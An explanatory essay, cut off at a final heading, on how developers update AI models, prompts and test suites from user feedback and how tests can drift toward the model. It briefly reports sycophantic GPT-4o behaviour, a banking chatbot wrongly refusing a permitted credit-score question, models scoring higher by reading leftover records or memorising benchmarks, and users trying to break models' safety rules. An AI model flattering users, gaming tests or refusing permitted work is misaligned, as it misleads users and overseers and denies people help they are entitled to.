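# Updating AI Models and Their Tests from User Feedback

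## The feedback loop, the model and the tests

Companies keep changing their AI language models after release, and much of the guidance for these changes comes from users. Users press a thumbs-down button, write to support or post a bad answer online. Developers read these complaints and change the model, and the same users then try the new version, which completes a feedback loop. Developers also turn the complaints into tests that help decide whether to release the next version. These tests are useful because they stay close to what people actually do with the model. But because the same people and complaints shape both the model and its tests, test results can improve without the model getting any better.

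### What developers can change

Users talk to a system that includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers can change a model by training it, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network act on one another. Without changing the weights, they can also change the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the software places before the user's message, or settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. An update is any change to the deployed system that can alter its behaviour, whether to weights, prompt or settings.

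Developers change a model's weights by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as ideal answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating is called the reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec. The Model Spec is OpenAI's written statement of how the model should behave.

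Changes to prompts and settings can make an AI product worse even when the model's weights stay the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly weaker results but much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and a month later Anthropic reversed the change. In April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop.

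### What a test suite contains

A test case is one input together with the criteria its output must meet. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, give a small example for an AI agent, a model that can use tools. The input is a question about the weather in Mountain View, California. A few lines of code check whether the agent ran a web search. The agent can word its reply in any way, but it fails if it answered from memory.

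Those lines of code are the grader, which decides whether an output meets the criteria. A person can also be the grader, as can a second language model, called an LLM judge. Both usually need a rubric, which sets out the criteria in writing. The test suite is all the cases and graders that a team runs on each version. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one pass proves little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* ("evals" are tests of this kind) calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

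Most test suites contain capability tests and regression tests, and their scores mean different things. A capability test measures whether the model can do something. Anthropic advises starting these at a low pass rate, on tasks the agent still struggles with, because a suite it already passes gives developers nothing to aim for. A regression test checks whether something that used to work still works, so its pass rate should be near 100%, and any drop is a warning. Once a model passes a capability test reliably, the test can "graduate", as Anthropic puts it, and become a regression test.

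Adding the capability and regression scores together is a bad idea. Suppose a suite has 50 tests of each kind, and the old version passes 10 capability tests and all 50 regression tests, for a total of 60. The new version passes 17 and 45. The total rises to 62, but five things that users relied on no longer work. Mullen and Gunderman would care much more about those five failures than the two-point gain, because for them the main purpose of a suite is to give confidence that a new prompt, tool or model has not made the agent worse overall.

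An acceptance test is a test whose result counts towards the decision to release an update. In 2025, OpenAI's safety tests, which focused mostly on malicious users, could block a release, while its tests for invented facts and deception were used more to track progress.

### One turn of the loop

In *Data-Model Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) explain a tool they built for developing a prompt and its tests together, with the example of a banking chatbot. They use "model" to mean the prompt, since that is the part most application developers can edit. The bank wants the chatbot to answer questions about money and politely decline all others. A customer asks how to manage a credit score while preparing job applications. The chatbot refuses, saying the question is about employment, and the customer complains.

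The next step is triage, in which a reviewer reads the complaint and decides what went wrong, if anything. The chatbot may have broken a clear rule, or it may have correctly refused a request and the customer disliked the refusal, in which case the chatbot should stay as it is. In this example, the rule has a gap. The reviewer marks the reply as bad and notes that questions about credit scores deserve an answer even when the customer mentions a job search.

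The team then turns the customer's question into a test case, and Lee and Kahng's tool generates three similar questions for the reviewer to label, to check that the reason holds beyond one complaint. Next, the team makes the update, in this case by adding a line to the prompt, though another team might fine-tune the weights. The tool runs the new prompt against every case collected so far and shows the old and new replies side by side. An LLM judge rates the replies first, and the reviewer can overrule its ratings.

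Someone must then approve the result. At OpenAI in 2025, a candidate version went through automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and finally a trial with a small number of users. After release, the cycle starts again. In its guidance on automated testing, Anthropic asks the team that owned each incident in live use to write a test for it, which then stays in the suite permanently. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, who described the work as never-ending. One who had spent two months adjusting prompts said that "at some point we just had to settle."

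These steps are easy to do in the wrong order. For example, an engineer might respond to a complaint by editing the prompt, see that the new answer looks fine, and save it as the expected answer. The resulting test only records what the model did, because nobody decided beforehand what it should do.

### Twenty failures and a perfect score

For example, a model might fail 20 tests in a suite of 100. After looking into the failures, the team fixes ten of them by changing the model. For the other ten, it concludes that the model's answer was already acceptable and changes the expected answer to match. The new version scores 100%.

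The new version scores 100% whether the ten corrections were right or wrong. If all ten were right, 90% was the correct score for the old version and 100% is correct for the new one. If all ten were wrong, the new version fails on the kinds of real requests those ten tests represent. The suite now counts those wrong answers as correct, so a later model that answers correctly will lose ten points.

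The team can at least find out where the points came from by scoring both versions against both sets of answers. If the fixes disturbed nothing else, the result looks like this:

| | Original answers | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 90 |
| New version | 90 | 100 |

Half the rise comes from the model and half from the answer key. This kind of double scoring is not always possible. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules to cases, a team can rescore its existing responses if only the expected answer or the grader changes, but needs new responses if the question or the supplied text changes. Even a complete table gives no evidence on the main question, which is whether the ten new answers are correct.

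Answer keys contain many mistakes, so not every changed answer is cheating. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and eight unchanged models gained 7 to 10 points on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because 96.12 was marked wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. It scored 95% after repairs to the grading and with less restrictive software around the model. Persistent failure is often a sign of a bad test. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that every classifier failed.

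So a team that studies its failures will find real errors in the answer key, but only those that lowered its score. In the example of the 100 tests, nobody looked at the 80 that the model passed. Correcting a whole key can change a score far less than the number of errors suggests. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from images that an earlier model could not classify. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet photographs in it had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet scoring the best model against what people had found in each image changed its accuracy by only 1.0 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

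Whether a correction can be trusted depends on where the new answer came from. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a revised benchmark for deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Models flagged suspicious items, and independent experts then settled the answers under a rule fixed in advance. On the 211 items whose answer changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5. From the score alone, a reader couldn't tell this from a team rewriting the answer key to suit its model. The reason to believe the result is that the experts were independent, although a wrong label that the models agree with is unlikely to reach them.

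Errors in a test's answer key can inflate the model's score and also make its prompt worse. An automatic process that edits a prompt to raise test scores will fit the prompt to those errors too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that one corrupted label in a compliance suite led such a process to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt, because without them the output matched the label.

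### Four changes that look alike

A rising score, or a disagreement between the model and its tests, can have several causes, and people who run these loops often mistake one cause for another.

Reviewers' standards can change as they grade, which is called criteria drift. A reviewer who has read two hundred replies may reject an answer they would have accepted on the first day. The new standards may well be better, because the reviewer has learned more about what the product needs, but the change makes old and new grades hard to compare.

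A correct test can also become wrong because the world changes. The SelfAware benchmark, from 2023, gives China as the most populated country, so a model that correctly answers India is now marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions with time-dependent answers in five well-known factual benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers were out of date by July 2025. These figures are rough because the current answers came from an automatic search, which human checks found to be right about nine times in ten.

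A model overfits when it gets better at a fixed set of tests without getting better at the task. Errors in the answer key can reveal this. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looks for speech recognisers that reproduce the mistakes in a benchmark's transcripts instead of writing down what the speaker said, which improves their score but makes their transcription worse. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), one reward model (a model trained to rate answers) agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had flagged as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. The likely explanations are that its training data included the test data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

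In test drift, by contrast, the test suite changes until it agrees with what the model does, whether or not that is right. The clearest measurements come from ordinary software. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past code changes from three open-source projects and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote regression tests while seeing only the faulty code, and revised them until they passed, as such tools normally do. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they would fail once somebody repaired it, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. After several later changes to the code, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests still enforced their fault. These percentages will not carry over to language models, because the faults were artificial and the code was ordinary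 software, but the same problem should still occur, since it requires only a test writer who assumes that current behaviour is correct.

Criteria drift and test drift are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both a person changes an expected answer to be closer to the model's output. Sometimes the same change is both. For example, a reviewer who reads one model's prose every day for six months may come to think that good answers sound like that.

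### Why not freeze the tests?

Permanently freezing the tests prevents them from drifting towards the model, but it does nothing about the other problems. It also makes overfitting worse, because every update is another chance to fit the model to the same fixed tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that expert engineers screened before its release in August 2024. For a time, every major developer reported scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws. One problem's tests rejected any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. The problems and their solutions had also ended up in training data, and all the leading models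 OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

A frozen suite also cannot gain tests for failures that nobody had thought of when it was written. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had no release test for that behaviour, and could not have added one afterwards if its suite had been frozen.

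Freezing the tests temporarily makes much more sense. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed regression suite that runs whenever the model version, prompt templates, search ranking or underlying documents change, with each result compared to earlier ones. The suite stays fixed during each comparison. Between comparisons, the team can add cases and correct answers, provided it also runs the old version on the revised suite, so that nobody mistakes the effect of revised tests for an improvement in the model.

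## Collecting user feedback and judging what it shows

New test cases usually start with something a user did or said, but most users say nothing when an answer fails them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked at least one failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One reason is that most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 50% of failures.

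Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the users' questions to newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as silent. But the 50% figure is more informative, because this part of the study paired single questions with new answers and no user was there to complain.

### Ratings and comparisons

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give a clear signal from very few people. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated about 0.6% of turns, probably because few people want to interrupt their work to press a button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations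 and personal writing, so a team that relied on them would learn a lot about tone but very little about skills such as arithmetic. Users often give hearts as a friendly way to end a chat, and seldom give one to a refusal, even when refusing was right.

Ratings carry some information about satisfaction. At Meta, when the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Comparing ratings between tasks is riskier. *Working with AI* (2025), which uses thumbs data from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that people who do some kinds of work may rate more harshly, so it adds a language model's judgement of whether Copilot finished the task.

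Users also approve of answers that mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had evidently come to believe something false. Users can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. Approval was below average when Claude's advice had led users to act against their own values, and those users often expressed regret.

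In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares conversations from the Arena with those in WildChat. The Arena's visitors come mainly to test models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and badly defined tasks. They sometimes praise a model for complying when they try to get it to break its safety rules. Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't show that either one is good enough to use.

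### Complaints and corrections

Written complaints are more useful than ratings because they can include a reason. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. A small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 43% of planted errors on its own and 78% when given a simulated complaint. On answers that real users had complained about, the figures were 26% and 53%.

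An LLM judge may not detect the benefit of such repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested one on planted errors that a stronger model had repaired only with the help of the complaint. The judge compared the repaired and unrepaired answers side by side and preferred the repaired one just 55% of the time. On real conversations the rate was 34%, but that figure is less reliable because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of which answers were repaired.

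Most complaints lack detail. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and some of that was as brief as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users to find out why. The obstacles included checking whether an answer was right and putting the problem into words.

Programmers object far more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents and found that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The users were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, so they are probably keener than most. They can also run the code and see it fail, which someone asking for medical advice cannot do.

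The gap between 4% and 46% also depends on what researchers count and how they find it. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 108 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. The labelling rules in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) count a message as pushback if the user corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent's work, but not if the user supplies information that the agent could not have had. Under these rules, "use European dates" is a correction if the original request asked for European dates, and new information if it did not.

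The tone of a user's next message is another source of feedback, and a much larger one than ratings. In the Google study, about 7% of turns sounded negative and 1% positive, together 13 times the share that users rated. The automatic labels matched human ones 75% of the time. Pasted error messages looked like anger at first, so Nam and colleagues removed them. Even a correct label shows only how the user felt, and a right answer can annoy someone who doesn't understand it.

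### What users do with an answer

Behaviour costs the user no effort, so it covers many people who would never press a button. It is also the hardest signal to read. Aparicio, Arcadinho and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language to SQL in low-code platforms*, built a tool that turns a plain request into a database query, and recorded whether developers kept or changed the result. Each action has two possible meanings:

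| | Developer keeps the query | Developer changes the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query was right | Success | Developer changed their mind |
| Query was wrong | Unnoticed failure | Useful correction |

The team retrained its model only on queries that users had changed, and used a second model to filter out changes that no longer matched the original request. This removes many of the edits users made because they had changed their minds, but it doesn't catch wrong queries that developers kept.

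The same problem affects AI-written code. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the code agents wrote stayed in the version the developer saved. The share was 65% when the agent wrote almost all the code and 56% when the developer wrote some of it too. The higher share may mean that the agent did better work, or that developers didn't check it closely. Security flaws point towards the second explanation, since code written almost entirely by agents introduced more than three times as many flaws per line as code the developer helped write.

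Rephrasing a request usually suggests that the answer missed the point, although the user may have noticed that their first wording was unclear. Leaving was the most common pattern among Potts and Sudhof's silent failures, but it is even more ambiguous because satisfied users leave too.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers. Using these recordings raised the accuracy of predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. However, the gaze tracking needs webcam access, which is a lot to ask of ordinary users for a gain of nine percentage points.

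### Four explanations for one report

A user's report may reveal a fault in the model, a test, or the specification, which is the written statement of how the model should behave. Or the user may want something that other people don't. Most of the evidence for deciding between these explanations comes from two experts who independently judge the answer while consulting the specification.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to change |
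|---|---|---|
| Fault in the model | A clear rule covers the case, and both experts find that the answer breaks it | The model |
| Fault in a test | Both experts reach the same verdict, and the test gives the opposite one | The test |
| Gap in the specification | The experts find no rule that applies, or read the rule differently | The specification first, then the model and tests |
| Preference others do not share | The answer follows the specification, and most people with the same request would not want the change | Nothing for everyone, though perhaps this user's own settings |

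More than one row can apply. If the model gave a wrong answer and a test passed it, both need repair.

The reviewer should first run the request several times, because a model that fails once in 20 tries needs a different investigation from one that fails every time. Constant failure can also mean that the test is broken. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, for example, the tests required a function name that the description didn't mention. Anthropic advises catching such tests early by writing a reference answer for every test and confirming that it passes.

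Experts can't settle every case. In a simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result, but the test marked this as a failure. The test is wrong if the airline is happy for customers to use the loophole; otherwise, the policy has a gap. Only the airline can say which, so a case like this should go to whoever owns the specification.

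Negative feedback often reflects a user's private preference rather than a fault in the model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If the user had mentioned being vegan at the start, the same complaint would show a fault in the model. The researchers used a model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 48% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. A team that acted on every complaint would therefore spend about half its effort fitting the model to individual tastes.

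Many complaints about a behavior do not by themselves show that the model made a mistake. A thousand people may dislike a refusal that the specification requires. Their complaints are a good reason to reconsider the rule, but the model did what its developers asked.

### Estimating how often the model fails

Complaints help reviewers find failures but are a poor basis for estimating how many there are. Suppose a product has 10,000 conversations in a week and users complain about 5% of them. Reviewers read 200 random conversations with a complaint and 200 without, and find failures in 60% of the first group and 4% of the second.

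| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Conversations read | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Failures found | 120 | 8 | 128 |
| Conversations that each one read stands for | 2.5 | 47.5 | |
| Estimated failures | 300 | 380 | 680 |

The raw failure rate of 32% (128 out of 400) is nearly meaningless because it depends on how many complaints and how many other conversations the reviewers chose to read. If they had read 300 complaints and 100 other conversations, the expected raw rate would have been 46% for the same product.

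To correct for this, the team weights each conversation by the number of conversations it represents. The 120 failures with complaints represent 300 in the whole week, and the eight without complaints represent 380. The weighted failure rate is 680 out of 10,000, or 6.8%, and 56% of all failures had no complaint.

The estimate depends heavily on those eight conversations, since one more or one fewer would change the overall rate by almost half a percentage point. With eight failures in 200, the true rate among conversations without complaints could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The overall rate could then be between about 5% and 10%, and the silent share between roughly 40% and 70%.

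If the team mainly wants a more precise estimate, it should read more conversations that nobody complained about. Reading 350 of those and 50 complaints would cut the margin of error from about 2.6 percentage points to 2.1. But the team would find only about 44 failures instead of 128, so if it needs examples to fix, it should keep reading complaints. Either plan works with the right weights, as long as reviewers choose at random within each group. If they pick conversations that look interesting, the team can't tell how many others each one represents.

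### Dividing cases between training and testing

A confirmed failure can be used to train the model or to test it, but it should not be used for both, because a model can pass a test by memorizing the answer. Splitting conversations at random does not fully separate training from testing, because one person's conversations can end up in both sets. The Google developers averaged 17 conversations each. If a team randomly assigned 80% of conversations to training and 20% to testing, a developer with 17 would have a 98% chance of appearing in both. The tests would then cover the same projects, in the same person's phrasing, as the training data.

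The usual remedy is to put all of a user's reports in either the training set or the test set. That still fails when many users report the same problem. If users file 40 complaints about a broken currency converter in a day, and 30 go into training and ten into testing, the test mostly measures whether the model learned about that converter. All reports with the same cause belong in the same set.

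Near-duplicates also need a separate search, because some have no obvious link. Users retry a request with one word changed, and different people paste the same homework question. Software can compare the texts and flag close matches for a person to check. When one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test, deleting the training copy keeps the test usable. Artificial variants should go in the same set as their originals. For example, Lee and Kahng's tool generates three similar questions for each complaint, and all four should stay together. The successive edits that Aparicio and colleagues collected for a single database request should also stay in one set.

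Every case also needs a record of the signal that brought it in, the size of the group it came from and how many cases reviewers read from that group. Without those two numbers, nobody can work out the case's weight later. The record should also include the date, the model version and a code for the user or incident, so that people can check the split.

Training and test sets may need different mixtures of cases. Aparicio and colleagues collected new training examples from the kinds of query their model handled worst, but tested it on a set that matched how often customers made each kind of query. Testing only on the kinds it handled worst would have made the product look much worse than it was for its users.

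### Testing a model while it learns

Expert labels are expensive, so a team may want to choose its test cases as carefully as its training cases. Yu, Shi and Yu (2023) developed a way to do this without distorting the score in *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns*. After each round of training, their method picks a small "quiz" from a large pool of unlabelled examples for a person to label. It favours examples whose error is likely to be far from the model's average error, since these help most in estimating that average precisely.

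A quiz chosen this way does not represent the pool, so the method weights each result:

$$\hat{R}=\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $L_i$ is the model's error on example $x_i$, $p$ is the chance of drawing that example in a purely random sample, and $q$ is the chance of drawing it with the method used. If the method made an example twice as likely to enter the quiz as purely random sampling would have, that example counts half as much.

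The same method applies to the 10,000 conversations, with $L_i$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Half the readings went to the 500 complaints, so each complaint had a 1 in 1,000 chance on any one draw, compared with 1 in 10,000 under uniform sampling, which gives it a weight of 0.1. Each of the other conversations had a 1 in 19,000 chance, which gives a weight of 1.9. The estimate is (120 × 0.1 + 8 × 1.9) ÷ (200 × 0.1 + 200 × 1.9), which is 6.8% again.

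Old quizzes remain useful after the model changes. Yu and colleagues run the current model on all of them, weight the examples within each quiz, and combine the quiz results. Quizzes that give more precise estimates for the current model get more weight.

The method can also move some quiz examples from the test set to training. It favors examples on which the model did badly, so it reweights the remaining ones to correct for the quiz becoming easier. In experiments on three image datasets, moving 50 of each quiz's 100 examples to training improved the models slightly but made the estimates of their performance worse, especially in the early rounds. Moving 83 of every 100 examples instead of 20 made the squared error of the final estimate 2 to 11 times as large, depending on the dataset.

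Yu and colleagues could measure this damage only because they had set aside 10,000 labelled examples that they did not use in training or in the quizzes. A team that reuses its test cases needs an untouched set for the same reason.

User feedback is harder to correct than these image collections because the researchers chose $q$ themselves, whereas nobody knows the probability that a particular annoyed customer will write in. The formula also works only if every case has some chance of being selected. If a team reads only complaints, failures that nobody reports have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. Reading a random sample of the conversations that drew no complaint solves both problems, because the team then sets the probabilities itself.

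## Turning failures into test cases

A test copied from a single complaint covers only one version of the problem. The banking chatbot refused a job seeker's question about credit scores. Testing that exact question shows whether the chatbot now answers it, but not whether it will help someone who asks about credit scores during a divorce. Before writing tests, the team has to decide what kind of failure the complaint represents.

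### From one failure to a rule

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) breaks this work into five steps. It is the published version of their 2025 paper, and its new title replaces "model" with "prompt", which is what the developer edits.

The tool first looks for failures before users complain about them. It gives a language model the current prompt and asks for customer questions that the prompt leaves unclear, such as the one about credit scores and job applications. The developer reads the chatbot's replies and marks each one correct or incorrect. In a simulated trial on comment moderation, 64% of the inputs found this way exposed a failure, compared with 3% when Lee and Kahng asked for typical inputs.

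Next, the developer states why the reply is wrong. The tool suggests two reasons, and the developer can pick one or write another. In the banking example, the reason also covers customers who mention "other life events". This is a guess, because the only evidence so far is about employment.

In the third step, the tool generates three similar questions to check the guess. They keep the supposed cause of the failure and vary the rest. If the chatbot fails on all three, the reason probably describes a general fault. If it helps a customer who is moving house and refuses only those who mention jobs, the developer should narrow the reason to employment.

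The tool then proposes a new line for the prompt, such as an instruction to always answer questions about credit scores, and the developer can accept, edit or reject it.

Finally, the tool adds the original question and the three related questions to the test set, then runs the new prompt against every case. Rerunning only the four new cases would miss the most likely side effect. A chatbot told to *always* answer questions about credit scores may also answer a customer who wants to look up an ex-wife's score, and only a test whose correct answer is a refusal would reveal this.

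### Evidence for the five steps

Lee and Kahng tested whether stating a reason and probing similar inputs make a difference. They replaced the developer with simulated users, each following fixed rules about which comments to allow, and ran the resulting prompts on 20 real posts. The starting prompt agreed with the simulated users 40% of the time. One revision raised this to 43% without the reason and probing, and to 50% with them. Over eight cycles, accuracy peaked at 59%, with more than half the gain coming in the first cycle. The steps seem to help, but these scores are low for a yes-or-no decision, where a coin flip would average 50%.

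The study with real people had 16 participants, all students in South Korea with some knowledge of AI. Each wrote two moderation prompts, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews. They used the full tool for one prompt and a simpler editor for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. Afterwards, they labelled 20 real posts as acceptable or problematic, and Lee and Kahng checked how well each prompt reproduced its writer's labels.

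Participants built an average of 14.2 test cases with the full tool and 7.9 with the simpler editor. The full tool's tests were also more useful, since 52% exposed a failure at some point, compared with 27% of the simpler editor's. On the 20 posts, prompts written with the full tool had an average F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.56.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are problematic, and recall is the share of problematic posts that the model flags. In terms of counts,

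$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts correctly flagged, $FP$ the number wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number missed. Suppose a participant considers six of the 20 posts problematic, and the model flags eight posts, including five of those six. Its precision is 5/8, its recall is 5/6, and its F1 is 10/14, or 0.71. If it had missed one more problematic post, F1 would have dropped to 0.62. So a single post can move one person's score by almost as much as the average difference between the two interfaces.

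Averaging over 16 people makes the result steadier. If the interfaces were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 2.4% of the time (p = 0.024). The 2025 version of the paper reported 12 participants, F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.58, and a p-value of 0.088, which most researchers would not call significant. If the 16 participants include those 12, the newer p-value is too low, because adding people after an inconclusive result makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

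The bigger problem is that the simpler editor also lacked the AI assistance, which generated test cases, explored similar inputs and suggested changes to the prompt. The study therefore can't show whether participants did better because they developed the tests and the prompt together or because a language model did much of the writing. The larger test sets are also unsurprising, since the tool adds three cases for each failure a participant probes. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same AI help and let only one keep a growing test set.

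Participants labelled the 20 posts after using each interface, and reading many borderline comments may have changed their standards. Some of the improvement in agreement could therefore come from participants moving towards the model's judgments.

### Writing a fair test

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Teams often put off writing tests because they think they need hundreds, but this smaller set is enough early on, when changes tend to have large effects. With 50 tests, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 80% is unlikely to be luck, but a rise from 80% to 84% means only two more tests passed, so a mature product needs a larger set.

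Two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good task, and they should be able to pass it themselves. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. The evaluation organisation METR found a subtler mismatch in its own tasks. The instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions got worse results than models that ignored the target.

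When the experts disagree, the team shouldn't just take a vote. Some of Lee and Kahng's participants struggled because the tool offered only "correct" and "incorrect", and the borderline cases mattered most. A third label, "unclear", would let the team send such a case to whoever owns the specification and keep it out of the acceptance tests until there is an answer.

Anthropic recommends having a reference solution for every task. If it passes the tests, it proves that the task is possible, but not that the tests accept other correct answers. One SWE-bench Verified problem required a function called `get_annotation`. The official solution used that name, so it would have passed. A different correct solution, written by someone who hadn't seen the tests, would have exposed the fault.

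Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude did better than it should have because it read the record of code changes left by earlier attempts.

Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to write test tasks because they are close to the users and know which failures make customers leave. An engineer can check the technical details afterwards.

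### Testing both sides of a rule

Customers complain when a chatbot refuses to help, but few complain when it helps with something it should have declined. A test suite made only from complaints therefore rewards a chatbot for answering everything.

When Anthropic added web search to Claude, the team tested both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything. Getting the model to search neither too often nor too rarely took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests. The proportion of each kind also matters, because a model that always searches scores 80% if 40 of 50 tests need a search, but 50% if 25 do.

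The most useful pairs of test cases differ only in the detail that determines the right response. A bank might pair a customer's question about her own credit score with the same question about her ex-husband's. *AdaT²* (2026) automatically generates such cases on both sides of the boundaries in a company's written policy. Its trials cover airline, retail, telecom and banking agents.

Planning tests around rules and abilities, instead of waiting for failures, is older than chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers list the abilities a language system needs, such as handling negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind uses simple examples with known answers. The second changes something irrelevant, such as the city in an airline review, and checks that the result stays the same. The third makes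 a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding an insult to a review should not make the system rate it as more positive.

CheckList also gives evidence that collecting past complaints is not enough. The Microsoft team that built a system for judging whether text is positive or negative already added new examples to its tests after fixing bugs that customers reported. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the team still found many bugs it hadn't known about. Before the session, Ribeiro and colleagues had tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." All three failed at least 90% of the time.

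Much of the benefit came from the list of abilities. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each, those with the list found 5.5, and those who also had software for generating examples found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance.

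Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, then had a language model propose the tests. In their system, AdaTest, a person checks and organises the proposals, which steers the model towards better ones. The team fixes the bugs, then resumes testing. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. Lee and Kahng's tool works the same way, but also has the person give a reason, which it turns into a line of the prompt.

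### Retiring redundant cases

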